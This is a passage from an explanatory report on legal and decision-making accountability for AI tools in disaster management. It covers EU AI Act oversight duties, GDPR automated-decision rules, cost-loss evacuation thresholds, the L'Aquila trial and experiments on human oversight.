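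SAPEA, writing before the Commission's draft appeared, reached the same view in a summary box, which excludes general warning tools from the high-risk category unless they affect dispatch or public benefits. It also gives the example of a French company that supplied German regions with predictions during the 2021 floods, and concludes that such a provider would now have to meet the high-risk requirements. That conclusion does not follow, because the example describes early warning and damage assessment and does not mention dispatch or benefits. Agencies that accepted it would take more care than the law requires, and residents would expect protection they do not have.

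SAPEA also notes that the Act exempts AI that a member state uses for military or national security purposes, whether or not the use is on the list. The Act still applies to AI used in ordinary civil protection, but a government that handled a chemical attack as a security matter could use its AI tools outside the Act.

### What Article 14 asks for

The human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

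The article does not prohibit high-risk systems that operate without a human in the loop, although SAPEA tells emergency managers that it "explicitly prohibits" them, including in emergency response. The article requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally check a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have used the same wording if they had wanted a person to approve every ambulance dispatch. The Commission's wildfire example also includes software that dispatches crews automatically, which the Commission classes as high-risk, not as forbidden.

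A narrower version of SAPEA's claim is correct. An agency could not leave an automatic dispatcher running unmonitored, because effective oversight requires someone to watch the system. But the Act permits a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, and does not generally require a human "in the loop", who approves each decision.

Applied to a night shift, the article is much clearer about equipment than about time. A stop button that only clears the operator's screen would not comply, and neither would a display that hides the information needed to interpret a ranking. Oversight has to be "commensurate" with the risk, but that word does not specify a number of minutes, so one regulator might accept a ten-minute window and another might not.

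### The agency's own duties

Even when a vendor supplies a working stop button, the town has to provide someone who can use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them support. For the river town, support could reasonably mean a second person on the night shift and a forecaster who can be reached by telephone.

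The town must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. During a flood, suspension could remove the call-ranking software when the queue is longest. The Act does not solve this problem, so an agency needs a manual procedure that its staff have practised.

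Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which probably justifies keeping logs from emergency systems longer, because an ombudsman or a court may not review a case until a year after a flood. The duty may not cover logs that a vendor holds on its own servers, so a town that wants to show who saw which output, and when, should write access to them into the contract.

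Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. They must also tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. This notice is easy to include on an aid form, but a recorded notice on an emergency call would take seconds that the caller may not have.

Before first use, public bodies must also assess how the system may affect fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the rule, which also covers private organisations that provide public services. The assessment begins with the agency's own process, so for the aid score it would describe what happens to a household whose papers are under water as well as how the software calculates the score. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis of the duty, argues that it is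 a minimum and that member states may demand more of their public bodies. They cannot demand more of providers, whose obligations are the same across the EU, so a government that wants stricter rules for flood aid would have to apply them to its agencies.

Testing a system for discrimination often requires sensitive data, such as who has a disability. The *Digital Omnibus* now allows agencies to process such data for this purpose, as an exception and only where strictly necessary, even when the AI is not high-risk. The town could use the new rule to check whether its evacuation ranking fails people who cannot manage stairs, but it would need another legal basis to draw up a rescue list of those people.

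SAPEA compared the Act's requirements with the tools that crisis agencies were using or piloting in 2025, such as software that assesses damage from satellite images, reporting assistants built on language models, and evacuation planners. It found gaps in every category it examined.

| Requirement | Gap that SAPEA observed |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Nobody assesses risks continuously or monitors the tool after launch |
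| Good, representative data | Training data are often incomplete, biased or poorly documented |
| Transparency | Many models are "black boxes" that are hard to audit |
| Human oversight | Agencies do not consistently keep a human in the loop or test the arrangement under stress |
| Technical documentation | Documents are often informal or belong to the vendor |
| Conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before sale | Most humanitarian and civil protection tools have not had one |

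The table records expert judgement. SAPEA names no individual products and gives no counts, so the table cannot show how many tools fall short or by how much. Some of the tools may not be high-risk, in which case their developers have no legal duty to close the gaps. Even so, the row on oversight is worrying, because oversight that nobody has tested under pressure is likely to be weakest in a real emergency. SAPEA suggests an EU toolkit for crisis agencies, with checks before launch and stress tests afterwards.

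### Who may demand an explanation under the Act

Under *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's page, a family whose aid score puts them below the line for emergency cash can ask the town for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The family doesn't have to show that the score was wrong. A caller whom the control room's software ranked too low could probably use the same right.

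According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk will not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear what a family can demand before then.

An explanation does not reverse a decision, so the family would have to use the town's appeal procedure or go to court under national law to overturn it. It can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The law firm Steptoe notes that any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain, so a residents' association could do so without waiting for an individual victim. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the same regulator. These bodies come closer to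 a full forum than anything in the international principles, since they can question a provider or an agency and the regulator can impose consequences. The Act itself gives the family no claim to compensation.

The resident whose street got no warning has even less legal recourse. If the forecasting model is not classified as high-risk, she has no right to an explanation under Article 86, and there are no high-risk duties for a regulator to enforce on her behalf.

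### Data protection and the officer who always agrees

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) predates the AI Act and covers any automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software is AI. SAPEA notes that an agency may process personal data to protect somebody's vital interests or serve an important public interest, and that the regulation's preamble mentions natural disasters. The agency must still collect only the data it needs and keep it secure.

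Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency can make such decisions only when a contract requires it, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. For example, a parliament could pass a law authorising automatic flood payments. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

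The article fits the river town's cash payment better than its phone alert. A household that the payment software wrongly rejects loses money because of a decision about that household. An alert goes to every phone on the low ground and involves no judgement about any one person. A missing alert fits even less well, because the resident would have to identify a decision about her when the software had done nothing.

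Article 22 is also limited by the word "solely". If a clerk approves every rejection, the town can say that a person decided. Adding a human approver may therefore take a decision outside Article 22, although it does not take the system off the AI Act's list. This gives agencies an incentive to have someone sign off in name only. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An aid score that clerks nearly always follow looks like a similar case.

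*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It is effective when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm or making outcomes fairer. A clerk who reads every file carefully and has full power to change the score could still miss the errors that matter. Her oversight would look meaningful without being effective, and reviewers could tell only from the results.

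The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that an operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect automated the decision. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants their agency to presume that the decisions are automated and to apply effective oversight. One of its examples is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017. Officers kept the final say over whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

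Overseers can lack power as well as attention. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS treats this as symbolic oversight. The same would be true of a flood committee that can see the evacuation ranking but cannot change it.

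Its advice on welfare systems applies to disaster aid with little change. Software should recognise cases that do not fit its criteria, such as conflicting income records or undocumented hardship, and pass them to a person. After a flood, undocumented hardship may be the norm. An agency that followed the advice would then need many more caseworkers in the week when it could least spare them. That shortage of staff may be why automatic scoring appeals to agencies.

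The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so a rejected family could not win a case by citing the presumption. The family can still complain to its national data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. These rights may help it more than the AI Act. According to an analysis of the Act's Article 86 published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right is likely to remain less important than its GDPR equivalent, partly because it applies only to high-risk systems.

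### Washington and Ottawa

The United States imposes these duties through instructions to its own agencies. Under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, an AI use is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and arrange human oversight. Where appropriate, affected people should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

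Because this test is based on effects, it could cover a flood forecast that the EU's list leaves out. Coverage depends on whether the model's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and a forecaster who weighs a model against gauges and experience can argue that it was only one input. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive some of the requirements. The memorandum applies only to the federal government, while states and counties order most evacuations. Residents appeal to the agency that made the decision, and the memorandum creates no new regulator to oversee it.

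Federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory includes its disaster agency, FEMA, and lists software that examines aerial images for damaged buildings so that analysts have fewer to check. The entry gives the software's purpose, but a homeowner can't learn from it why the software didn't flag her house as damaged, and the inventory gives her no right to ask.

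Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making deals more directly with individual decisions. A federal department that automates all or part of an administrative decision must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. The department must publish the result, explain decisions to the people they affect and tell them how to challenge the outcome. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, which is roughly the rule SAPEA read into Article 14.

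The directive would suit an aid-eligibility score, since granting or refusing aid is an administrative decision about a client. A flood forecast is not such a decision. The directive also excludes provincial and municipal emergency services, so it would impose no duties on the fictional river town if the town were in Canada.

### A legal basis for relying on the software

All of these rules restrain agencies that already want to use AI. Some officials have the opposite difficulty, because no law authorizes them to act on what the software shows. Outlook Business' *Legal, Policy Framework Needed to Enable Usage of AI in Disaster Management* reports an example that Sujit Mohanty, a senior official at UNDRR, gave at the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. A district magistrate has to decide when to evacuate, how many people to move and where to send them. Mohanty argued that the available apps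 would "sit there as dashboards" until legal backing and enabling policies allowed the magistrate to rely on them.

This is one official's view, given in a conference speech, and the report of the speech cites no case of a magistrate who ignored a good forecast for lack of a law. The worry is still understandable, because a magistrate who evacuates a town on the advice of an unapproved app has no official basis for defending the decision if no flood comes. Waiting for the official bulletin is safer for the magistrate, even though the delay may put residents at risk.

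The European rules would not help much. Compliance with the AI Act shows that an agency has met its duties over a system, but it does not give a mayor the power to order an evacuation or establish how much weight a forecast deserves. A law that did these things would have to specify which forecasts an official may rely on, who checks them and how often. It would also have to protect a magistrate who departs from the software for good reasons. If the law protects only those who follow the software, officials will get used to letting its output stand, as with the river town's one-sided paperwork. Legal backing for a forecast would not be enough by itself, because a magistrate with an approved forecast of a 60% chance of flooding would still need to know whether 60% is high enough to order people out.

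## Decision rules fixed before the disaster

Whether a 60% chance of flooding justifies an evacuation depends on what it costs to move people and what they stand to lose by staying. A council can estimate both months before a flood. This is the main argument for attaching accountability to rules that public bodies agree in advance. If nobody can deliberate in the minutes before impact, public bodies have to deliberate earlier, and a forum should question the people who took part.

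SAPEA's reviewers apply the argument to AI and want officials to settle the thresholds for action, the priorities and the weight of different losses before a crisis. These should stay the same whether the forecast comes from AI, a statistical model or an expert. The software estimates the probability of a flood, and people have already decided what probability warrants action. An official who follows such a rule can justify the decision even when it turns out badly.

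In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro, who teaches business ethics, considers late human intervention too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard, and wants accountability to follow "the chain of design decisions" as well as the chain of command. Santoro gives the hypothetical example of dispatch software that sends too many police patrols to minority neighbourhoods. An officer who corrects its recommendations one by one does not fix the cause, which is in the training data and in somebody's choice of what counts as risk. Santoro offers no figures on how often overrides fail. The article makes a good case for careful design, but a weaker one for doing without a duty officer who can override the software.

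### From a probability to a decision

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, traces it to papers from 1952 and 1977. The rule uses the probability of the event (*p*), the cost of acting (*C*) and the loss that acting avoids (*L*).

CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, sets out the possible outcomes. An agency that acts pays *C* whether or not the event occurs. An agency that does nothing pays *L* if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Acting therefore costs *C* every time, while doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which is the same as

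*p* > *C* / *L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the probability above which a person should take precautions, so the same forecast can justify acting for one person but not for a neighbour. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, at which everyone whose ratio is below 10% should take precautions and those above it should not.

In the river town, suppose evacuating the low ground costs €2 million and avoids €20 million in losses if the river floods. (The houses flood either way, so *L* covers only what evacuation can save, above all the residents' lives.) The threshold is 2/20, or 10%. The 60% forecast at 3 a.m. is six times the threshold, so these figures clearly favour evacuation.

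Evacuating on a forecast of 12% is harder to defend in public. If the forecasts are calibrated, a flood will follow 12 of every 100 evacuations ordered at that level. The other 88 will be false alarms, but they do not show that the forecasts were wrong. The 100 evacuations cost €200 million and avoid losses of €240 million, so the town is €40 million better off, although residents will remember 88 nights in a sports hall when no flood came.

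The result depends heavily on calibration. If floods follow only 6% of the 12% forecasts, the same evacuations avoid €120 million in losses and the town loses €80 million overall. A council that adopts a 10% threshold therefore needs evidence that the vendor's percentages match how often the river floods. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) describes how an AI system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead calculates such percentages. The system produces many versions of the coming rain, and the probability is the share that exceed a set rate. If 6 of 50 versions exceed it, the forecast is 12%. That share is a trustworthy probability only if the versions differ from one another about as much as the real weather might differ from the forecast.

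The basic rule also assumes that the town must decide now or never. If the town can wait for a better forecast, the rule needs a last safe hour for leaving as well as a percentage. Suppose the forecast is 12% at six in the evening, and by midnight it will either rise to 50% (one time in five) or fall to 2.5%. Leaving at midnight still costs €2 million, but avoids only €16 million of the €20 million loss. If the forecast rises, the town pays €2 million to leave and has an even chance of losing the remaining €4 million, so the average total is €4 million. If it falls, everyone stays and the average loss is €0.5 million. Waiting therefore costs €1.2 million on average, against €2 million for leaving at six, even though 12% is above the threshold. But if the only road out will be under water by midnight, waiting costs €2.4 million on average and the town should leave at six.

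### Whose costs and whose losses

Most of the political choices behind the threshold, *C* divided by *L*, are in how the council sets those two numbers. Suppose *C* is €2 million, made up of €0.8 million for buses, shelters and overtime, which the town pays, and €1.2 million in wages and trade, which residents lose. *L* is €20 million if an evacuation before a flood saves four lives, which the council values at €3.5 million each, and avoids €6 million in lost cars, belongings and rescue costs. The table shows how the threshold changes when the council changes one assumption at a time.

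| Assumption | *C* (€ million) | *L* (€ million) | Threshold | Decision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2 | 20 | 10% | Evacuate |
| Count only the town's own bills | 0.8 | 20 | 4% | Evacuate |
| Add €1 million for harm to frail people during the move | 3 | 20 | 15% | Stay |
| Value each life at €1 million | 2 | 10 | 20% | Stay |
| Value each life at €7 million | 2 | 34 | 5.9% | Evacuate |

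No forecaster can say which row is right. A better model would make the 12% figure more accurate, but the council would still have to decide what a life is worth and whether to count a cleaner's lost shift.

Adding up all the losses also hides who bears them. The cleaner loses a day's wages on each of the 88 dry nights, while a salaried office worker loses nothing. The council could compensate hourly workers, which would leave the total unchanged but make the rule fairer. It could also set a lower threshold for the care home because its residents need more time to leave. But moving them is riskier, and the measures of vulnerability used to justify a lower threshold can be biased. SAPEA accepts minimising expected loss as one basis for a rule, but says fairness, proportionality and the duty to protect people should count too. A council might reasonably decide never to evacuate the care home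 last, even if that would minimise expected loss.

### Judging the rule on quiet nights too

Forums usually examine a warning rule after a disaster, when it is hard to assess well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people examine forecasts only when a catastrophe has followed, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy. For example, a mayor who evacuated the town every time it rained would have a perfect record if forums reviewed only the floods, because nobody would examine the unnecessary evacuations.

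A fair test of the town's rule includes every night, whether or not it ends in a flood. Suppose an auditor runs the rule on 1,000 simulated nights of heavy rain, 50 of which end in a flood. With the 10% threshold, the town evacuates 200 times, including before 40 of the floods, and misses the other 10. The evacuations cost €400 million and the missed floods cost €200 million, which together average €0.6 million a night.

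The auditor then needs a baseline and a best case to compare this with. Without a forecast, the cheapest policy is never to evacuate, which costs €1 million a night. With perfect forecasts, the town would evacuate only on the 50 flood nights, at an average cost of €0.1 million a night. The rule has saved €0.4 million of a possible €0.9 million a night, or about 44%. Forecasters call this share the relative economic value. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than knowing how often floods happen, and negative for one that is worse.

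Suppose the council tires of false alarms and raises the threshold to 50%. The town then misses 30 floods, the average cost rises to €0.66 million and the value falls to about 38%. It looks far more competent because it evacuates only 30 times and is right 20 times, but it was better off under the lower threshold, even though four out of five evacuations were false alarms.

Vendors can use the same measure to make their products look better than they are. *MW-Nowcast* tries every available threshold for each ratio of cost to loss and reports the best value. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a town that has to fix its threshold beforehand may do worse than the published figure. The council should ask vendors for the value at its own threshold.

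### Money that moves on a forecast

Aid organisations use rules of this kind in anticipatory action, which means agreeing in advance on a forecast trigger, a sum and a list of recipients so that help can arrive before the worst of the disaster. The IRC's 2022 pilot in Nigeria worked this way. It paid out about US$326,000 in all, and nobody had to launch an appeal or argue about the amount while the water rose.

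The river town's cash payment could work in two steps. If the forecast showed a 30% chance of flooding five days ahead, staff would check the register and the bank would prepare the payment file. Two days ahead, the money would go out if the chance was still above a second threshold. If not, the payment would be cancelled and the log would record why. Cancellation has to come before the transfer, because the town can hardly ask people to return money they have spent on food.

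Unlike an evacuation threshold, the second threshold depends on whether the council regards money paid to a household that stays dry as wasted. Suppose the scheme pays €400 to each of 500 households, €200,000 in total, and early cash avoids €500,000 in losses when a flood comes. If the council treats the whole payment as a cost, the threshold is a 40% chance of flooding. But a poor household that stays dry still has the €400. If the council counts three quarters of the payment as useful even without a flood, the cost falls to €50,000 and the threshold falls to 10%, although the forecast is the same.

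A payment rule can also send money to the wrong place. GiveDirectly's payments in Mozambique missed the villages that the floods hit hardest, and it responded by calling for more triggers and more freedom over where to send money. That criticism of the rule's design concerns the people who chose the trigger more than anyone on duty that week. A fixed rule provides certainty, but the money it commits to one district is not available for another.

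### Seconds before the shaking

Earthquake early warning leaves even less time for judgement. The sensors detect an earthquake that has already begun, and the alert has to arrive before the shaking. Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so it reaches a town 70 kilometres away in about 20 seconds. If detection and delivery take eight seconds, residents have twelve seconds to get under a table, or two if a reviewer takes ten seconds to approve the alert.

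People therefore have to govern these alerts by deciding in advance how many stations must detect the shaking, how large the estimated earthquake must be, and how strong the expected shaking must be before a phone sounds. Each of these criteria trades speed for certainty. Waiting for another station makes a false alert less likely, but it delays the alert for everyone, including people near the epicentre, who face some of the strongest shaking and have the least time to react.

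The cost-loss rule suggests a low threshold for most of the public, since an unnecessary minute under a table does little harm. A surgeon in the middle of an operation, or a railway that has to brake every train, may need a higher one. *GenCast* reports its results for a range of cost-loss ratios because some users will act on a small chance and others only when they are fairly sure. A single public alert cannot suit them all. The operator could send the raw estimate to hospitals and railways and let them choose their own thresholds, but it would still have to choose one for everybody else.

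Members of Congress asked USGS for its criteria after ShakeAlert issued a false alert. For a system this fast, that is probably the most useful question an oversight body can ask, and it doesn't have to wait for a failure to ask it. A legislature could review the criteria every year, along with the number of seconds each safeguard takes.

### The L'Aquila trial

Before an earthquake, scientists can give only low probabilities, which officials may be tempted to turn into reassurance. In the winter of 2008–09, a series of small tremors alarmed people in the Italian town of L'Aquila. After a shock of about magnitude 4 on 30 March 2009, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission. The commission, an expert body that advises the department, met the next day. *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial*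 (Marzocchi, 2013) reports three main conclusions from the minutes: nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake in the short term was unlikely. Residents could not tell from these conclusions whether to sleep indoors.

Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave them a clearer message. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he said in a television interview that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy. He recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting, and it aired afterwards. Most experts consider the claim about energy false, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

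Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. The court found that the seven had assessed the risk badly and given the public incomplete and overly reassuring information, so that people who normally went outside after a tremor stayed in bed. It accepted that predicting the earthquake was impossible. Many scientists believed that the defendants were on trial for failing to predict it, but Scotti, in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, shows from the court's almost 1,000 pages of reasons that this was a misunderstanding.

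To establish that link, the court heard relatives describe how each victim had behaved during earlier tremors and whether this had changed after the meeting. It excluded some deaths, such as that of an elderly woman who had always slept near her door so she could get out quickly, but whose roof fell too fast for any precaution to have saved her.

In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the judge, Marco Billi, considered them more guilty because they had gone along uncritically with a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso. On 10 November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It cleared De Bernardinis on 16 counts, convicted him on the other 13 and reduced his sentence to a suspended term of two years.

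Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from the national geophysics institute, INGV. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Bertolaso was acquitted in a separate trial, as ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016) reports. Some families also sued the state. The local appeal court later refused compensation to the families of seven students because it saw no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the students, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*. It also ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs.

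SAPEA cites the trial as a warning about the legal risks of confusing an uncertain forecast with a decision rule. The final verdicts fit this reading fairly well, since the courts cleared the people who had given the forecast and convicted the official who had turned it into advice. The first judgment fits less well, because Billi faulted the risk assessment itself, and clearly separating forecasting from deciding would not have answered that charge. It also would not have stopped an official from giving an interview before the experts had met.

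A rule agreed beforehand might still have helped. After the earthquake, the Civil Protection Department asked an international commission how to use forecasts. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the commission recommended publishing probabilities openly, standardising alert procedures and basing the threshold for each alert level on costs and benefits. It acknowledged that the chance of a large earthquake may rise many times over and still be less than 1% a day. If the threshold for evacuation were 10%, no town would ever evacuate on such a forecast. But a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it avoids is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. Residents of L'Aquila already had an easy precaution, which was to go outside after a tremor. The reassurance discouraged this, the one measure that a low probability could justify.

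Scientists' advice and officials' decisions are also hard to keep separate in practice. Fearnley, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, observes that officials have to combine uncertain hazard information, in which they are not expert, with the social and political circumstances of their area. They therefore rely heavily on scientists to recommend what to do. A scientist whom a mayor asks for advice during an emergency would find it hard to reply that the decision is the mayor's job. If the council has already set a threshold, the scientist can give the probability and the mayor can look up what action the rule requires.

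### Where the software ought not to operate

A threshold is valid only in the conditions it was designed for. Engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car can drive itself, such as a dry motorway in daylight. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds a moral operational design domain, which covers where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. SAPEA suggests that crisis agencies define one for their AI tools.

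The river town's phone alert is within both limits when the two gauges agree and the water level is within the range of the model's past data. On a small stream with no gauge, the town should still warn people, but the software can't do it. By contrast, software could easily rank households when there is one rescue boat for two flooded streets, but SAPEA would keep morally difficult trade-offs away from AI because AI cannot take part in democratic deliberation and its mandate to make such choices is doubtful.

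The evacuation threshold is also a moral trade-off, since it weighs lives against wages, but the council made that trade-off itself and the software only compares a forecast with the threshold. If the council had voted on a rule for the boat, such as taking people who cannot climb stairs first, the software might help to apply it. Without such a rule, the software's developers would have made the choice without being asked to.

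The limits only work if a computer or a tired person can check them at 3 a.m. Software can test "Hand over to the duty officer if the gauges differ by more than 20 centimetres", but "Use only in suitable conditions" is too vague to check. *Meaningful human control* also requires people and the AI to have compatible pictures of the system and its surroundings, so the officer's screen would have to show that the model has left its domain instead of continuing to display the last green map. The paper treats both requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and leaves the detailed measures to each application.

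### When the flood is like no other

The strongest practical objection to fixed rules is that the worst disasters may not resemble the ones the rules were written for. A threshold based on river levels doesn't cover a dam that fails on a dry day. Models are also unreliable for events unlike their training data. SAPEA supports setting rules in advance but says that people must be able to redefine the problem when their first approach fails. Recent work on tropical cyclones suggests that models are getting better at predicting rare extremes, but people can't set a threshold for an event nobody has thought of.

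Santoro would respond by putting more into the model, since developers can include any cue regular enough to guide an experienced responder. This works for a stuck gauge, which leaves a recognisable flat line in the data, but not for something that no responder has seen.

A better reply is to write down what happens in situations the rule doesn't cover. If both gauges stop reporting during heavy rain, for example, the town could send the warning by default, because a needless alert does much less harm than a missed flood. The town could also give the duty officer a button to send an alert, which she now lacks, for nights when residents report water and the model shows no flooding.

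A weakness of this reply is that handing control to a person in the strangest situations gives her the hardest decisions when she has the least time. The handover also depends on the software recognising that conditions are unfamiliar, which an overconfident model may fail to do. Default actions reduce the problem because they need no deliberation, but somebody still has to foresee the kind of failure, if not the specific event. The objection is a reason to limit what a fixed rule covers, but it does not show that improvising would have worked better in ordinary floods, which are the majority.

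### Values inside a number

Another objection is that a numerical threshold obscures the political choices used to set it. The duty officer's screen shows "10%", which looks like a fact about rivers. The value of €3.5 million assigned to each life is in an appendix that few residents will open. Councillors who inherited the figure can say they are only following the rule.

But an official who decides by instinct also weighs lives against false alarms, and nobody can see how much weight each gets. Once the council has written its figures down, a resident can dispute them, for example by pointing out that *C* leaves out her lost wages or that *L* is calculated as if everyone owned a car. Whether she can do so before the vote depends on the procedure. Publishing a spreadsheet afterwards would meet a duty of transparency without giving her any influence.

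*Public Engagement in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* argues for involving citizens in the decision because most precautions need their active cooperation. It suggests that risk analysts could act as intermediaries between seismologists and the public. In their response to SAPEA's review, the EU's Chief Scientific Advisors similarly stressed that the availability of AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making, according to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*.

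The river town could present the table of thresholds at a public meeting, ask hourly workers and the care home how an evacuation would affect them, and record how each councillor votes on the figures. The rule could then expire at the end of each council term unless the new members renewed it. Councillors would then have to defend the thresholds every term, even if they had not set them.

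## Experiments and trials of human oversight

Even after a council has voted on its thresholds, it depends on a duty officer to notice when a gauge sticks. Laws and decision rules can give the officer the power to step in, but they do not show how often she would use it well. This is still unknown for crisis tools. SAPEA found no consistent testing of these tools under stress and no evidence on which level of human control suits which task, although researchers have studied levels of control for weapons, automated vehicles and health care. SAPEA's experts had less than six months and searched selectively, so they may have missed some studies, but they would probably have noticed a large body of tests.

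Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, are common in medicine but hard to run in disasters, because a flood reaches a whole town at once. For some judgements, such as how vulnerable a district is, there is no known correct answer to check the software's against. For others, such as reading satellite images, SAPEA says AI is already so common that no unassisted work is left to compare it with. SAPEA suggests European benchmarks for crisis AI, starting with early warning and damage assessment. It also notes that high stakes and time pressure change how people make decisions. A test in a calm office may therefore overstate how well officers and their software would perform in a real disaster.

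The closest evidence comes from online simulations and from ambulance dispatch. A busy dispatch centre takes more than 100,000 emergency calls a year, and ambulance crews or hospitals can later determine what was wrong with each patient.

### Ten emergencies for a drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied whether people feel less responsible for a machine when the software that supports them limits their choices. They recruited 280 members of the public through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and kept 274 for the analysis. The task required no experience with drones.

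Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

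In the first nine rounds the support was perfectly accurate, so a correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, how far they themselves had caused the outcome and how much they had known.

People with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than people with two or six, who felt about as responsible as each other. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. The paper's results include a significant difference in ratings of the AI between the groups with one and six options, but its abstract reports no change. It is therefore unclear whether participants shifted blame to the AI or felt that there was less blame overall.

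The group with one option also made the best and fastest decisions in the first nine rounds. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, the support improved performance only when it left people nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also question whether the law should require human oversight where a safe design leaves the human with nothing useful to add.

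The river town's mayor, who signs or refuses the recommended evacuation order, faces something like the one-option screen. If the result carries over, the human could feel least responsible under the arrangement that sounds most accountable, in which a human approves every action. The comparison is limited because a mayor can ask for alternatives, and refusing to evacuate has real consequences. In the experiment, rejecting every action did nothing to rescue the drone, and participants did so in less than 2% of decisions.

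The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people catch a machine's mistakes. In the only round where the support failed, no choice would have prevented the crash, so the researchers measured how people felt after a failure they could not have avoided. A forum has to judge whether a person was responsible, which, according to Sterz and colleagues, depends on the power and knowledge that person really had. An officer may feel guilty even if she had neither, or feel that the computer decided even if she had both. An inquiry would therefore learn more about her responsibility from a copy of her screen than from her feelings.

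### Sorting pictures against a machine

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (D'cruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of software with that of people who had experienced disasters. The software was right 88% of the time and the people 63.34%. The paper reports this gap of about 25 percentage points in relative terms, as 38.93% higher accuracy.

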